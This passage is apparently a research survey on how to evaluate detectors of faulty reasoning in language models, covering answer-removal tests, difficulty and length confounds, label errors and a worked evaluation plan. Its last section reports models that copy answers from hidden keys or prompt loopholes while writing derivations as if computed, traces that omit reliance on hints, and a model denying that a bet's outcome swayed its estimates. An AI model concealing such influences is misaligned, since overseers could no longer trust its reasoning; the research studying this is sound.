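Zollicoffer and colleagues call FORCE and REMOVE "necessary sanity checks, not sufficient guarantees of reasoning fidelity". They say that passing rules out only some kinds of dependence on the answer, and that this applies to TRACT too. The detector that looks for a 6 supports their claim that passing is not sufficient. But passing may not be strictly necessary either, because a detector that judges perfectly can fail the tests if many wrong outputs resemble trace D.

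### What REMOVE leaves behind

REMOVE deletes only lines that match certain patterns, such as "Final Answer:" and "The answer is", so the answer may remain elsewhere. In trace C, the working still contains the wrong price. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) found that some models also state an answer near the start of the output, where deleting the last line would not remove it.

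The prompt for CausalT5K makes this especially likely. It has the model state its conclusion as the fifth step, give a final answer of yes, no or refuse, and then explain that answer. Even after REMOVE has deleted the final answer, the output could still contain "the claim is not valid" in the fifth step and defend that verdict at the end. TRACT's identical scores on this benchmark are consistent with it using such text.

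Experiments in which a model reads a finished trace and then answers the question give mixed evidence on how much the trace's stated answer matters. Garcia (2026), in *The Last Word Often Wins*, gave Qwen2.5-3B traces for 300 school mathematics problems and introduced errors into the last third of each. These errors lowered accuracy by 76 percentage points when the traces ended with an explicit answer, but by 4 points when Garcia removed that answer.

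Garcia also gave models correct working followed by a wrong answer, as in trace D. Models with 3 to 7 billion parameters followed the wrong answer in 63% to 100% of cases. Phi-4, with 14 billion parameters, did so in 30% of cases, and Qwen2.5-32B in about 1%. A detector built on a small model could therefore depend heavily on the announced answer, even if its input includes the whole trace. The model that shortens traces for RACE has 8 billion parameters, but Garcia did not test it this way.

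*What Does Chain-of-Thought Contribute at Probe Time?* (2026) found much less dependence on the announcement. Removing sentences that declare the answer made little or no difference to the accuracy of a model that used the trace. Removing progressively more text from the end lowered accuracy gradually, with no sudden drop at the conclusion. This suggests that information useful for answering the question can be spread throughout a trace. REMOVE would delete very little of that information, so a detector could pass the test and still predict the answer from the remaining text without evaluating any of the steps.

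### Where along the trace a score changes

Zollicoffer and colleagues also examined which parts of a trace influence each detector. On GPQA Diamond, they revealed the traces one step at a time and recorded how much each new step changed the detector's score. They scaled the changes to between 0 and 1 for each detector, so the results show where in a trace a detector responds but not how strongly.

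The answer repetition and RACE scores changed little during the reasoning and changed most when the final answer appeared. The scores from non-contradiction, semantic entropy and the three embedding-based detectors changed strongly in the early steps and then levelled off. TRACT's changes were spread more evenly.

Some of these patterns follow from how the detectors work. Answer repetition has nothing to compare until the samples contain answers. RACE needs an answer to decide which steps to keep, so it was not built for unfinished traces. TRACT does not use the announcement, so the announcement cannot affect its score.

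The result for semantic entropy is harder to reconcile with FORCE. Its score of exactly 50.00 under FORCE implies that it compared only answers, but a measure that compares only answers should not respond strongly to early reasoning steps. Semantic entropy may have received partial traces in one analysis and only the extracted answers in the other. If so, the two analyses describe different versions of the detector.

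Evenly distributed changes are also weak evidence that a detector judges each step. Zhuang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *One-Token Verification for Reasoning Correctness Estimation*, trained a verifier to give a correctness score after any token of a trace. The target score after token *t* of *T* was

*cₜ = 0.5 + (y − 0.5) × t/T*

where *y* is 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Halfway through trace C, the target would be 0.25, whether or not the model had made its mistake yet. A verifier that matched these targets perfectly would change by the same amount at every token, although its labels contain no information about individual steps.

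Inserting an error at a known step and measuring whether the score changes there would be more informative than revealing the trace step by step. The step-by-step test shows only that new text affects the score, which could happen just because the text is longer.

### Changing the reasoning and keeping the answer

FORCE and REMOVE change the answer and preserve the reasoning. Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo (2026) also ran the opposite test, changing the reasoning and preserving the answer, in *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* They studied language models that judge whether a solution's reasoning is sound. CoT-Pass@k, a measure of mathematical ability, uses such a judge so that a lucky guess does not count as a success.

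The researchers took 720 correct solutions to mathematics problems in English, Turkish and Portuguese, generated by two small reasoning models, Qwen3.5-4B and Qwen3.5-9B. They made four altered versions of each solution. Three judges each assessed every version three times, and the majority of each judge's three verdicts counted. The table shows the percentage of solutions that each judge accepted.

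| Version of the solution | DeepSeek V4-Flash | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 92.9 | 97.8 | 90.1 |
| One number in the middle changed | 93.1 | 98.2 | 91.9 |
| Last quarter of the reasoning deleted | 85.1 | 92.1 | 86.7 |
| Only the final answer changed | 18.1 | 34.3 | 70.6 |
| Correct value changed throughout | 24.6 | 54.2 | 61.8 |

Changing a number in the reasoning made no clear difference to any judge, although the judges were prompted to strongly emphasize the reasoning process. Changing only the final answer made the two larger judges reject most solutions. These two judges were more lenient when the same wrong value also appeared throughout the reasoning, even though this version contained more errors.

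In the pens example, this would mean rejecting a trace that reaches £6 but announces £7, and more often accepting one that contains "8 − 2 = 7" and announces £7. The larger judges seem to have relied heavily on whether the answer matched the reasoning. The smallest judge, the one CoT-Pass@k originally used, accepted most wrong answers whether or not they matched the reasoning.

The judges may be better than their results on the changed numbers suggest. Taşaltı and colleagues did not check by hand whether later steps depended on each number, so a judge could reasonably have treated some changes as typing errors. That would not explain why the two larger judges accepted more solutions when the wrong value appeared throughout. The study also left out the strongest models, and GPT-5 did much better when it had to mark every step in Hard2Verify.

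This test detects a weakness that FORCE and REMOVE miss. A judge that checks only whether the working matches the answer could do well under FORCE, because the edit creates mismatches in wrong outputs. It would do badly when an error in the middle of the working leaves that match intact. Taşaltı and colleagues recommend that anyone proposing a judge for reasoning publish how it responds to inserted errors when the final answer stays correct.

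### When the answer is legitimate evidence

A detector that only has to find wrong answers, like ARS or REDE, may use any evidence that predicts them, including the answer itself. For this purpose, the relevant result is the AUROC on unedited outputs. A drop under FORCE shows only that the detector used the evidence FORCE removed.

*How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026) examines whether a judgement about an answer should depend on the reasoning at all. It argues that reasoning is a useful indicator when its validity matches the correctness of the answer, but that a flawed trace can still lead to a correct answer.

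Zollicoffer and colleagues' own results show how useful the answer is. Using unedited outputs, they combined TRACT with each of the other detectors by training a logistic regression on correctness labels. Adding answer repetition, the simplest measure, raised TRACT's AUROC in 19 of the 20 model-benchmark pairs. Adding semantic entropy raised it in 17, and adding RACE raised it in 15.

| Model | TRACT alone | With answer repetition | With the best partner for each benchmark |
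|---|---|---|---|
| Nova Pro | 59.05 | 79.05 | 79.05 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 74.59 | 77.40 | 80.01 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 71.53 | 79.54 | 84.10 |
| Llama-3-70B | 64.65 | 73.82 | 74.72 |
| Nemotron-30B | 78.38 | 85.71 | 88.31 |

The scores are averages over the four benchmarks. The paper's main summary reports the gains in the last column, which range from 5.4 to 20.0 points. These gains are somewhat optimistic because they use whichever partner was best on each benchmark. Answer repetition alone added between 2.8 and 20.0 points.

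Part of the gain may also come from training. TRACT normally has fixed weights, but the logistic regression can learn to reverse a signal that points the wrong way, as TRACT's signal does for Nova Pro on BBH-Tracking. But training did not always help. TRACT combined with cosine similarity scored only 20.08 for the same model and benchmark.

The researchers interpret the gains as evidence that TRACT and answer repetition contain different information. This is plausible, but the tables do not list answer repetition's own AUROC on unedited outputs. Without it, readers can see how much answer repetition adds to TRACT, but not how much TRACT adds to answer repetition. The missing comparison matters more to an operator deciding whether to analyse the traces at all.

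A detector presented as evaluating reasoning needs to use more than endpoint cues. *Joint Evaluation of Answer and Reasoning Consistency for Hallucination Detection* presents RACE as able to detect hallucinations even when the final answer appears correct, so its large changes under FORCE and REMOVE count against it. The changes in answer repetition don't count against that method in the same way, because it isn't presented as evaluating reasoning.

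## Other explanations for a high score: early answers, length and difficulty

FORCE and REMOVE change only the lines that announce the answer, so a detector can pass both tests and still get its AUROC from something other than the quality of the reasoning. Each of the following explanations needs its own control. A trace may state its answer long before the last line. Hard questions lead to more wrong answers and also to longer, more hesitant traces. A wrong answer may be recognisable from its wording alone, and some correctness labels are wrong.

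### Answers that appear before the last line

In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, Jan Kirin trained probes on Ouro-RLTT, a 2.6-billion-parameter model that runs its 48 layers four times for every token. The main task used artificial logic questions, each giving a few facts, some rules and a statement that is true, false or unknown. Kirin first cut each output at the words "FINAL ANSWER" and gave the probe only the hidden states from before the cut. Across 680 questions, the probe had an AUROC of 0.763, compared with 0.652 for simple features such as length and token confidence.

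An audit found that 871 (56%) of the 1,557 outputs with a readable answer, which came from 510 of the questions, had already stated the correct conclusion before the cut. Earlier versions of the paper were therefore wrong to describe this test as "strictly pre-answer", and the probe may have been checking a stated answer instead of predicting one.

The position of the cut can also reveal the label. On school mathematics problems, Kirin had cut the text at the answer line or at the first appearance of the reference answer, whichever came first. This was meant to hide the answer, but it made the length of the text depend on whether the answer was right. In the pens example, trace A would stop just before the 6 in "8 − 2 = 6". Trace C doesn't contain a 6, so it would continue to its answer line. A detector could tell the two apart just by checking whether the text breaks off in the middle of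 a calculation.

Kirin therefore ran another test on 599 new logic questions, using only the prompt and the first 48 tokens of each output. This was the longest tested length at which at least 75% of the training outputs had not yet stated an answer, and Kirin chose it without looking at the labels. A program then excluded the outputs that stated an answer within those 48 tokens. The remaining extracts were all the same length, so the probe could not use length either. It still reached 0.758, compared with 0.515 for token confidence, although only 45 of the 412 test outputs were wrong. The program missed answers under a bold heading, but leaving out the 15 affected outputs made little difference.

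Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning that Travels*, locate the point where the correct answer first appears in a trace. They split each trace into ten parts of roughly equal length and build ten prefixes, containing the first part, the first two parts, and so on. For problems from the AIME mathematics competition, whose answers are whole numbers, a program finds the first prefix that contains the correct answer as a standalone number. For multiple-choice questions (MMLU-Pro) and logic-grid puzzles (ZebraLogic), a language model looks for the complete answer in one continuous statement. The researchers checked 50 of its decisions on each of these two datasets and agreed with all of them.

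They then gave the prefixes to weaker models and made them answer immediately. When a weaker model eventually got an AIME problem right, its first right answer came at or after the revealing prefix in 94.5% of cases. On MMLU-Pro, 64.4% of first right answers came before that prefix, probably because the models already knew something about the subject. Removing complete answers may not be enough, as the puzzle results show. In 40.1% of cases a model got a puzzle right before the complete answer had appeared, but on average 82.8% of the answer's parts were already in the text when a model first succeeded.

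Before it can be used to test a detector, this method needs to search for the first answer in the trace, correct or not. It currently searches for the correct answer, which a wrong trace may never contain, so a cut based on it would depend on the label, as in Kirin's first mathematics test. Matching numbers can also give false positives, for example if a trace mentions six pens before it has worked out a price of £6.

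### Hard questions

A detector can get a high AUROC just by recognising which questions a model tends to get wrong. Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025) measured this effect in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*. They passed each question through a separate text encoder with only 22.7 million parameters and trained a classifier on the output to predict whether Llama-3-8B would answer correctly. The classifier's only information about Llama was the correctness labels used in training, yet its AUROC ranged from 0.67 to 0.83 across six datasets.

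Several shortcuts make this possible. A model may be strong in science and weak in history, so the subject of a question predicts the label. Yes-or-no questions are easier to get right by guessing. Some reference answers are incomplete. If a dataset lists only physics as Daniel Bernoulli's field, it counts other correct answers as errors, and a classifier can learn which kinds of question have this problem.

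Seo and colleagues then split one dataset, ParaRel, so that the training and test questions came from different subjects. The table compares the question-only classifier with a probe on Llama's hidden states.

| ParaRel questions | Question only | Probe | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original split | 0.826 | 0.888 | 0.062 |
| Different subjects in training and test | 0.576 | 0.703 | 0.128 |

The researchers treat the difference as an estimate of what the probe learns from the model. This assumes that the effects of question and model information on AUROC add up, which they may not. Even so, the original result of 0.888 clearly depended heavily on information in the questions. The study covers short factual questions and predictions made before the model answers, and Seo and colleagues caution against applying its findings directly to multi-step reasoning.

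Difficulty matters for reasoning too. In Kirin's 48-token test, prompt length and the number of rules needed for the proof alone gave an AUROC of 0.686. Kirin then generated outputs for 1,164 more questions from the two hardest levels and built a stronger baseline from token confidence and six facts about each question. This baseline scored 0.681 and the probe scored 0.683. Combining them gave 0.734, which is 0.053 above the baseline, with a 95% interval for the increase from −0.006 to 0.109. The baseline was stricter than any an operator could use in practice, because its six facts included which option was correct.

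A cleaner control is to compare a right and a wrong answer to the same question. A detector that only recognises difficult questions would rank such pairs correctly half the time. Kirin's probe gave the right answer the better score in 74% of 73 held-out pairs, compared with 52% for the baseline. The pairs came from only 43 questions, so the 95% interval is wide, from 64% to 83%. When every output was scored by a probe that had not trained on its question, the right answer scored better in 71% of 237 pairs.

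The two outputs in a pair can still differ in ways unrelated to the quality of their reasoning. In 78% of the 237 pairs, the model committed to an answer earlier in the wrong output than in the right one. The probe ranked 76% of these pairs correctly but only 52% of the others, so it may have been detecting signs that the model was about to answer too soon. Detecting those signs could be useful to an operator, but it is different from finding a faulty step.

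The result also has little support outside this model and task. The probe ranked 53% of 253 pairs correctly on school mathematics, and a probe for a closely related model ranked 57% of 102 pairs correctly on the logic questions. Both intervals include 50%.

### Length and wording

Even if a probe detects something beyond difficulty, the same information may be available in the text. A white-box method would then have no advantage over a simpler program that counts words. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) decided before evaluating their probes that a probe would count as using information in the hidden states only if its AUROC was at least 0.05 above that of the best baseline that didn't use those states.

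They generated 144,000 traces with each of two models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, on hard mathematics problems. Their text baseline used eleven features, including how often sentences contained words associated with checking or backtracking, where the final answer appeared, and the number and average length of sentences. None of these features measures whether a step is valid. A classifier made of many small decision trees combined the features into one score.

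| Detector | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Eleven text features, logistic regression | 0.755 | 0.738 |
| Eleven text features, decision trees | 0.778 | 0.773 |
| Probe on hidden states | 0.814 | 0.809 |

The probe reliably beat the text features, but by less than the required 0.05 for both models. It would have passed easily if logistic regression had been the only text baseline. A paper that compares its detector only with a simple text baseline may overstate what the hidden states contribute.

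Adding the probe's score to the text features raised their AUROC by 0.034 to 0.041, so the probe did add some information. Subhnil and colleagues also used regression to remove the effects of trace length, problem difficulty and three other variables from the probe's score. Its AUROC fell to 0.73 for the smaller model and 0.72 for the larger one, so it lost just over a quarter of its advantage over guessing. Regression removes only the relationships it models, so some influence of length or difficulty may remain.

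In Kirin's experiments, scores from the text alone also varied widely with the classifier used. On the first set of 48-token extracts, where the probe scored 0.758, a classifier based on word and character frequencies scored 0.641, and two language models fine-tuned to classify the same text scored 0.552 and 0.770. On the pairs of answers to the same question, the frequency classifier did about as well as the probe, ranking 75% of the 73 pairs correctly. If a single text classifier scores lower than a probe, that is therefore weak evidence that the text lacks the information.

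### Wrong traces that a probe misses

An overall AUROC also hides which errors a detector finds. Subhnil and colleagues sorted wrong traces into three types by having the model continue them from different points, usually eight times from each. The share of continuations that reach the right answer estimates *Vₜ*, the chance of success after step *t*. The researchers then calculated the best chance at that step or any later one:

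*V\*ₜ = max Vₛ, for all s ≥ t*

They consider a trace unrecoverable from the first step at which *V\** is 0.1 or less, which is the decisive step. Suppose the success rates at steps 0 to 5 are 0.75, 0.5, 0, 0.5, 0 and 0. The values of *V\** are then 0.75, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0 and 0, so the decisive step is step 4. The zero at step 2 does not count because the success rate rises back to 0.5 at step 3.

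The table shows how often the probe missed each of the three types. A miss means the probe gave a wrong answer at least a 0.5 probability of being right.

| Type of wrong trace | When it becomes unrecoverable | Missed, Qwen3-4B | Missed, Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gap | before the reasoning starts | 72% | 80% |
| Decisive-step failure ("PIT" in the paper) | partway through | 71% | 81% |
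| Near miss | never | 49% | 47% |

The threshold partly explains the high miss rates. Only about 17% of the 8B traces were wrong, so a well-calibrated probe will rarely assign an error a probability above 50%. But this does not explain why the probe missed so many more decisive-step failures than near misses. After the researchers controlled for length, difficulty, the position of the answer and the initial chance of success, a gap of 12.5 percentage points remained for the 8B model. For the 4B model, the gap was 3.7 points, below the 8-point minimum they had set in advance.

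One possible reason is that a model that has settled on a wrong approach proceeds smoothly, while a near miss still shows signs of conflict. This pattern makes the probe less useful for finding faulty reasoning, because it misses most of the traces in which a particular step caused the failure. The hidden states do contain information that could help. Another probe, trained partly on the success rates, tended to give decisive-step failures lower scores than near misses, though its overall AUROC was about 0.025 lower.

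The researchers also tested whether probes could find the decisive step. As a baseline they used a rule that depends only on the length of the trace:

*predicted step = round(f × (L − 1))*

Here *L* is the number of steps and *f* is a fraction fitted to other traces. If *f* is 0.75, the rule picks step 15 in every trace of 21 steps. For the 4B model, the rule came within two steps of the decisive one in 46.9% of 2,289 traces. A probe trained to find the decisive step averaged 46.3% and did not beat the rule in any of ten runs. For the 8B model, the only probe tested scored 42.9%, compared with 50.3% for the rule.

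The hidden states may still contain the information despite these results. An average of five probes beat the length rule by 2.6 points under one of two training settings. The labels were also noisy because they relied on a small number of continuations at every second step, and an error in the stored positions meant that about half of the readings for the final step came from an earlier one. Still, a probe can predict wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.81 without locating the failure any better than trace length does.

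### When the answer alone is enough

Some detectors can do well without the reasoning or even the question. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) had small models write conclusions to logical arguments, then compared probes with ten features of the visible answer, such as its length, format and completeness. For the 4-billion-parameter model, under the stricter of two grading standards, the visible features had an AUROC of 0.947, compared with 0.818 for the probe. The models often failed by writing fragments or half-finished conclusions, which made many errors obvious from the surface of the text.

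The researchers then gave the model a finished conclusion and asked whether it followed from the premises. Half of the 1,200 conclusions were valid, and the rest were made invalid by one change of meaning. Qwen3-0.6B answered "yes" every time, but a probe on its hidden states separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.96.

To find out how much of this depended on the logic, Villuri and colleagues removed the premises. A probe that used only the conclusion still reached 0.82, because some invalid conclusions were implausible in themselves. It reached 0.93 for negated conclusions. The conclusion alone was much less informative when the valid and invalid conclusions contained the same words in different roles. The probe then scored 0.92 with the premises but only 0.59 without them.

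A maze task removed all surface clues. An ant starts at the origin of a grid and follows a list of moves, and the model must judge whether a proposed final position is correct. For example, after three units left and two up, the correct position is (−3, 2). The incorrect positions were the correct endpoints of other paths, so correct and incorrect answers contained the same set of coordinates. A probe that used only the proposed position scored 0.500. When the probe also used the moves, it scored 0.704 on paths of two or three moves, but only 0.581 on paths of four to six.

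The maze was also much harder for the model than the logic task, so the contrast with 0.96 on the logic task does not measure the effect of surface clues alone. The hidden states also added less than the headline figure suggests, because the difference between the model's own scores for "yes" and "no" already had an AUROC of 0.887 on the logic task. For Qwen3-8B, the probe's lead over this simpler measure was less than 0.01. These experiments did not involve long reasoning traces, but the same design would work for them if researchers used the correct answers to other questions as wrong answers.

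Similar problems affect detectors for retrieval systems, where a model answers from documents it is given. In *Do RAG Hallucination Probes Need the Context?*, Magata and Shimomura ran existing answers through a model with and without the question and documents, then trained probes on the resulting internal features. On long financial documents, the probe with the question and documents had an area under the precision–recall curve of 0.97. The probe with only the answer achieved 80.6% of the full probe's improvement over chance. If chance were 0.5, for example, the answer-only probe would score about 0.88.

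On a test set with wrong answers written by Gemini 2.5 Flash, the answer alone did almost as well as the full input, but the signal was much weaker on TruthfulQA, where people wrote the wrong answers. A benchmark with machine-written errors may therefore partly test whether a detector can recognise a style of writing. Magata and Shimomura also shuffled the labels and replaced the answers with meaningless codes. These checks indicated that the signal came from the natural wording of the answers, not from a simple fault in the experiment.

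### Faulty labels

All of these comparisons assume that the labels are right. When Kirin reran the school mathematics test on 600 other problems, the original limit of 224 tokens per output gave an accuracy of 60.6% across all outputs. With a limit of 448 tokens, 94.2% of the readable answers were correct, but this figure leaves out outputs without a readable answer, so the two percentages are not directly comparable. Of the 2,400 outputs, 747 (31%) were right but had been labelled wrong.

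This kind of error favours detectors that use output length. If an output that needs more than 224 tokens counts as wrong, these detectors can predict the label without measuring correctness. In Kirin's original mathematics test, length features alone had an AUROC of 0.687, and some of that probably came from the token limit.

Grading by keywords causes a related problem. In the conclusion-writing test by Villuri and colleagues, a rule based on shared keywords marked 15.7% of answers as fully correct, while two language-model judges accepted only 5.5%. Keyword labels depend partly on wording, so any detector that responds to wording will appear to predict correctness. The effect can persist in a test on new problems because the same rule grades those answers.

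When errors are rare, changing even a few labels can shift a detector's score. Ouro-RLTT sometimes keeps writing after it has answered and gives another answer. On the first 48-token set, grading the first answer instead of the last changed 77 of 1,745 labels. The AUROC of the better fine-tuned text classifier fell from 0.770 to 0.523, while the probe's rose slightly to 0.777. Only 29 wrong answers remained in the test set, so neither figure is very stable.

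Other labelling errors have little effect on the score. Subhnil and colleagues found that their grader had rejected some correct answers, such as "true" where the reference answer was "yes". Correcting these labels changed the probe's AUROC by at most 0.004. The only way to know whether labelling errors affect a score is to correct them and repeat the test.

### A worked evaluation plan

Suppose a researcher has a trace-aware detector with an AUROC of 0.84 on 2,000 mathematics questions. The same model answered each question four times. All figures here are invented. The researcher first raises the token limit until nearly every output finishes, keeps the unfinished ones separate, and grades the rest with two independent methods. The AUROC falls to 0.80. The researcher then trains each baseline on the same questions as the detector and tests it on the same held-out questions.

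| Control | Detector | Comparison | What a good result cannot exclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected labels | 0.80 | 0.84 with the old labels | mistakes that both grading methods share |
| Question only | 0.80 | 0.68 | signs of difficulty that the baseline failed to learn |
| Length and text features | 0.80 | 0.75 | clues that a stronger text classifier would find |
| Final answer only | 0.80 | 0.76 | answers or partial answers repeated in the trace |
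| Text before any stated answer | 0.69 | 0.67 for question and text features | partial answers, or answers in a format the search missed |
| Right and wrong answers to the same question | 0.60 | 0.58 for text features | differences in timing or style between attempts |

The detector beats every baseline, by at least 0.04 on the full outputs, but each of those baselines uses only one kind of information. If a classifier that combines the question, the text features and the final answer reaches 0.79, the detector's real lead is only 0.01. The last two rows also suggest that the real lead is small, because little of the advantage remains once the answer and the question's difficulty can no longer help.

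The researcher should choose the baselines, the cut and the smallest meaningful improvement before looking at the results. They should compute confidence intervals by resampling whole questions, since four answers to one question are not independent. The comparison within questions also needs a large dataset. In Kirin's second set, only 130 of 1,164 questions had a usable pair of right and wrong answers. At that rate, 2,000 questions would give about 220 pairs.

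An operator who only wants to catch wrong answers also needs to compare the probe with a baseline that uses agreement among finished samples. Kirin combined this agreement with length, confidence and facts about the question in a baseline, and adding the 48-token probe did not measurably improve decisions about which answers to withhold. The probe can still be useful before the samples are complete.

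All six comparisons use the answer label, so even a clear lead in every row would not show that the detector judges reasoning. To show that, the researcher would also need step labels made without knowledge of the answer label, or a test with inserted errors like the one by Taşaltı and colleagues.

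## When the written reasoning is not how the answer was reached

A trace-faithful detector bases its score on the reasoning body. Reasoning is faithful if the text reflects what led the model to its answer. A detector can be trace-faithful even if the reasoning it reads is not faithful.

Suppose a tutoring model receives the pens question with a private note from the teacher that gives the answer as £6. The model copies the £6 and then writes trace A as its explanation: the pens cost £8, a quarter of 8 is 2, and 8 − 2 = 6. A perfect step checker would correctly mark every step as valid, but it would give the same result whether the model had calculated the price or copied it.

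In mathematics, a mismatch between the written reasoning and how the model reached its answer may not matter much to someone who only wants the answer. If the steps are valid and start from the right facts, the answer is right however the model found it. The mismatch matters more for estimates, forecasts and choices between defensible options, where the written steps do not determine the answer. Something missing from the trace can then decide the result without leaving an error for a checker to find.

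### Cutting the trace short

One way to check whether a model reached its answer by a route the trace doesn't show is to test how early in the trace it can answer. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) cut traces short and checked whether the model still gave the same answer. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (Wang, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) turned this test into TRACE, a score for individual outputs that is unrelated to the detectors TRACT and TrAC.

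One way to measure how early an answer is available is to cut a trace at several points, add markers that end the reasoning, and make the model answer immediately. For mathematics, five answers are sampled at each cut, and the share that succeed is plotted against the percentage of the trace the model had seen. The score is the area under this curve, and a large area means that the answer was available early.

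With cuts at fractions *f₁*, *f₂* and so on, and a success rate *p(f)* at each, the area is

*Σⱼ (fⱼ₊₁ − fⱼ) × (p(fⱼ) + p(fⱼ₊₁)) / 2*

Suppose the cuts come at 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of a trace. If the model answers £6 only at the last two cuts, the area is 0.25 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 1, or 0.375. If it answers £6 at every cut, the area is 0.9, the maximum for a curve that starts at 10%.

Wang, Joshi and colleagues designed the score to catch models that exploit loopholes in their training. In one experiment, they put the correct answer in the prompt, disguised as a problem number, and a 3-billion-parameter model learned to copy it. In one trace, the model tried to count the irregular triangles in a cube, reached −20, called this incorrect and then gave 24, the number in the prompt. The cuts showed that the model could already answer 24 much earlier in the trace.

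On mathematics problems of this kind, the score detected copied answers with an F1 of nearly 1. (F1 combines the share of alarms that were justified with the share of copied answers found.) A 72-billion-parameter model that read the full traces levelled off at about 0.7. It relied mostly on logical errors in the text, so it would find little evidence of copying if the written derivation was flawless.

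An easy question or a trace that states its answer early can also produce a large area, so a large area does not prove that the model copied its answer. Wang, Joshi and colleagues therefore compare each area with the model's average from before the training that might have taught it to cheat.

### A tutor with an answer key

In *Context-Masked Truncated Reasoning Audits for Answer-Key Dependence in LLM Tutors*, Shen, Shang and colleagues (2026) found another problem with the measure. They had Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct explain 1,000 GSM8K problems under three conditions: given only the question, given the question and a private note with the correct answer, or given the question and a private note with a wrong answer (always the correct one plus 1). The prompt told the model to write as if it were deriving the answer from the problem.

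The researchers then cut each explanation at the five points above and made the model answer at each cut. With the correct key in the prompt, the median area rose from 0.375 to 0.900. The model could still see the key when it answered, so the rise alone doesn't show that the explanations gave the answer away almost immediately. The researchers therefore removed the key from the prompt and repeated the test with the same explanations.

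| Explanation written with | Key visible at the cuts | Correct with no explanation | Correct after 10% | Correct after 100% | Median area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | no key | 11.6% | 11.3% | 78.4% | 0.375 |
| Correct key | yes | 99.8% | 99.7% | 91.9% | 0.900 |
| Correct key | no | 11.6% | 12.6% | 89.6% | 0.375 |

Almost all of the early success came from the key in the prompt, not from the written explanation. In 746 cases, the explanations with and without the key both reached the correct answer. Once the researchers hid the key, the two explanations differed in area by an average of −0.009, with a 95% interval that included zero.

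The key still influenced the answers. Accuracy on the full explanations was 78.2% with the question alone, 89.1% with the correct key and 61.3% with the wrong one. Of the 387 incorrect answers given with the wrong key, 272 (70%) were the number in the note. A cut explanation written with the correct key looked much like one written without it, so the test could not detect this influence from the text alone.

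The written explanation also affected the answer. With the correct key visible, success fell from 99.8% with no explanation to 91.9% after the full one, because an arithmetic slip in the explanation could override the key. The model may therefore have used both the key and its own working in many cases, and the study cannot show which one determined any single answer. The study also covers only one small model on easy problems, and nobody checked whether the steps were valid. A good step checker should catch many of the wrong-key answers, since valid steps from the right facts cannot lead to the wrong number.

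### How often traces leave out an influence

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) counted such omissions in 12 open reasoning models with 7 to 685 billion parameters. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions with and without a hint towards a wrong option. One hint said that a Stanford professor favoured the option, and another that the model had chosen it in an earlier conversation. In 10,276 cases, a model switched to the option that a written hint suggested.

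Claude Sonnet 4 then judged whether each trace acknowledged relying on the hint, and found that 30.3% did not. The share ranged from 10.1% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale to 60.3% for Seed-1.6-Flash. It also depended on the hint, at 64.5% when the hint was the model's supposed earlier answer and 20.6% when it was an answer from unauthorised access to the key.

These rates depend heavily on what counts as an acknowledgement. A second method, which looked for keywords and sent unclear cases to a panel of three models, put the overall omission rate at 17.4%. For Qwen3.5-27B, the two methods gave 31.7% and 1.1%. Young's hints were also blunter than those in an earlier study, which may partly explain why DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged hints in 74.8% of cases in Young's study and 39% in the earlier one.

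People who see only the final answer miss far more. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) searched the traces and answers in 10,506 similar cases for mentions of the hint. In 55.4% of them, the trace mentioned the hint but the answer did not, and in 11.8% neither mentioned it.

Models may mention a hint in the user's message more readily than other influences. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, gave 15 open models identically worded information about a user's preferences, such as political views, either in the user's message or in the result of a tool call. When an answer followed the preference, every model's trace was less likely to record the decision to follow it if the information had come from the tool.

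They also asked GPT-5.6-Luna to detect answers that followed a preference. Its AUROC was between 0.71 and 0.73 when it could read both the trace and the rest of the conversation. Including the trace raised AUROC by only 0.01 to 0.02 when the preference was in the user's message, and had no clear benefit when the preference came from a tool.

Omissions also occur without planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models on 4,834 pairs of opposite questions. One pair asked whether the Ajay River in India is south of the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina, and whether the salt flat is south of the river. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered no to the first question in 198 of 200 attempts, correctly arguing that the river is in the northern hemisphere. It also answered no to the second in 126 of 200 attempts,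 arguing instead that "south of" means little for places on different continents.

The researchers counted a pair as unfaithful if accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points and the errors matched the model's general tendency to answer yes or no to that type of question. The rate was 13.49% for GPT-4o-mini, 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a short thinking budget. This tendency may not be the only cause, because rewording a question can also change which facts a model recalls. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) also found, without planting a hint, that some traces omitted important parts of a model's decision.

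Newer models often ignore planted hints, so Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026), in *Value Leakage*, tested whether a model's own values affect its answers. They asked for the total number of spots on all living giraffes and mentioned a bet that would send money to a good cause if the estimate fell on one side of a threshold and to a bad cause if it fell on the other. In one case, the good cause would benefit if Claude Opus 4.6 answered below 40 million. Its estimates fell from 54 million to 52.6, 48, 41 and finally 36 million. At 48 million, the summary of its trace included "that's my honest answer regardless of how the question is framed".

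Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored about 0.8, and GPT-5.6 scored 0.16, on a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means always landing on the good side. The researchers developed the tasks mainly on Claude models, so the scores are not a fair ranking. Gemini's summaries often described aiming for the good cause, while Claude's often denied any influence. Raw traces from Claude Opus 4.8 almost never acknowledged the influence. The summaries did so more often, so a summary can look more candid than the trace behind it.

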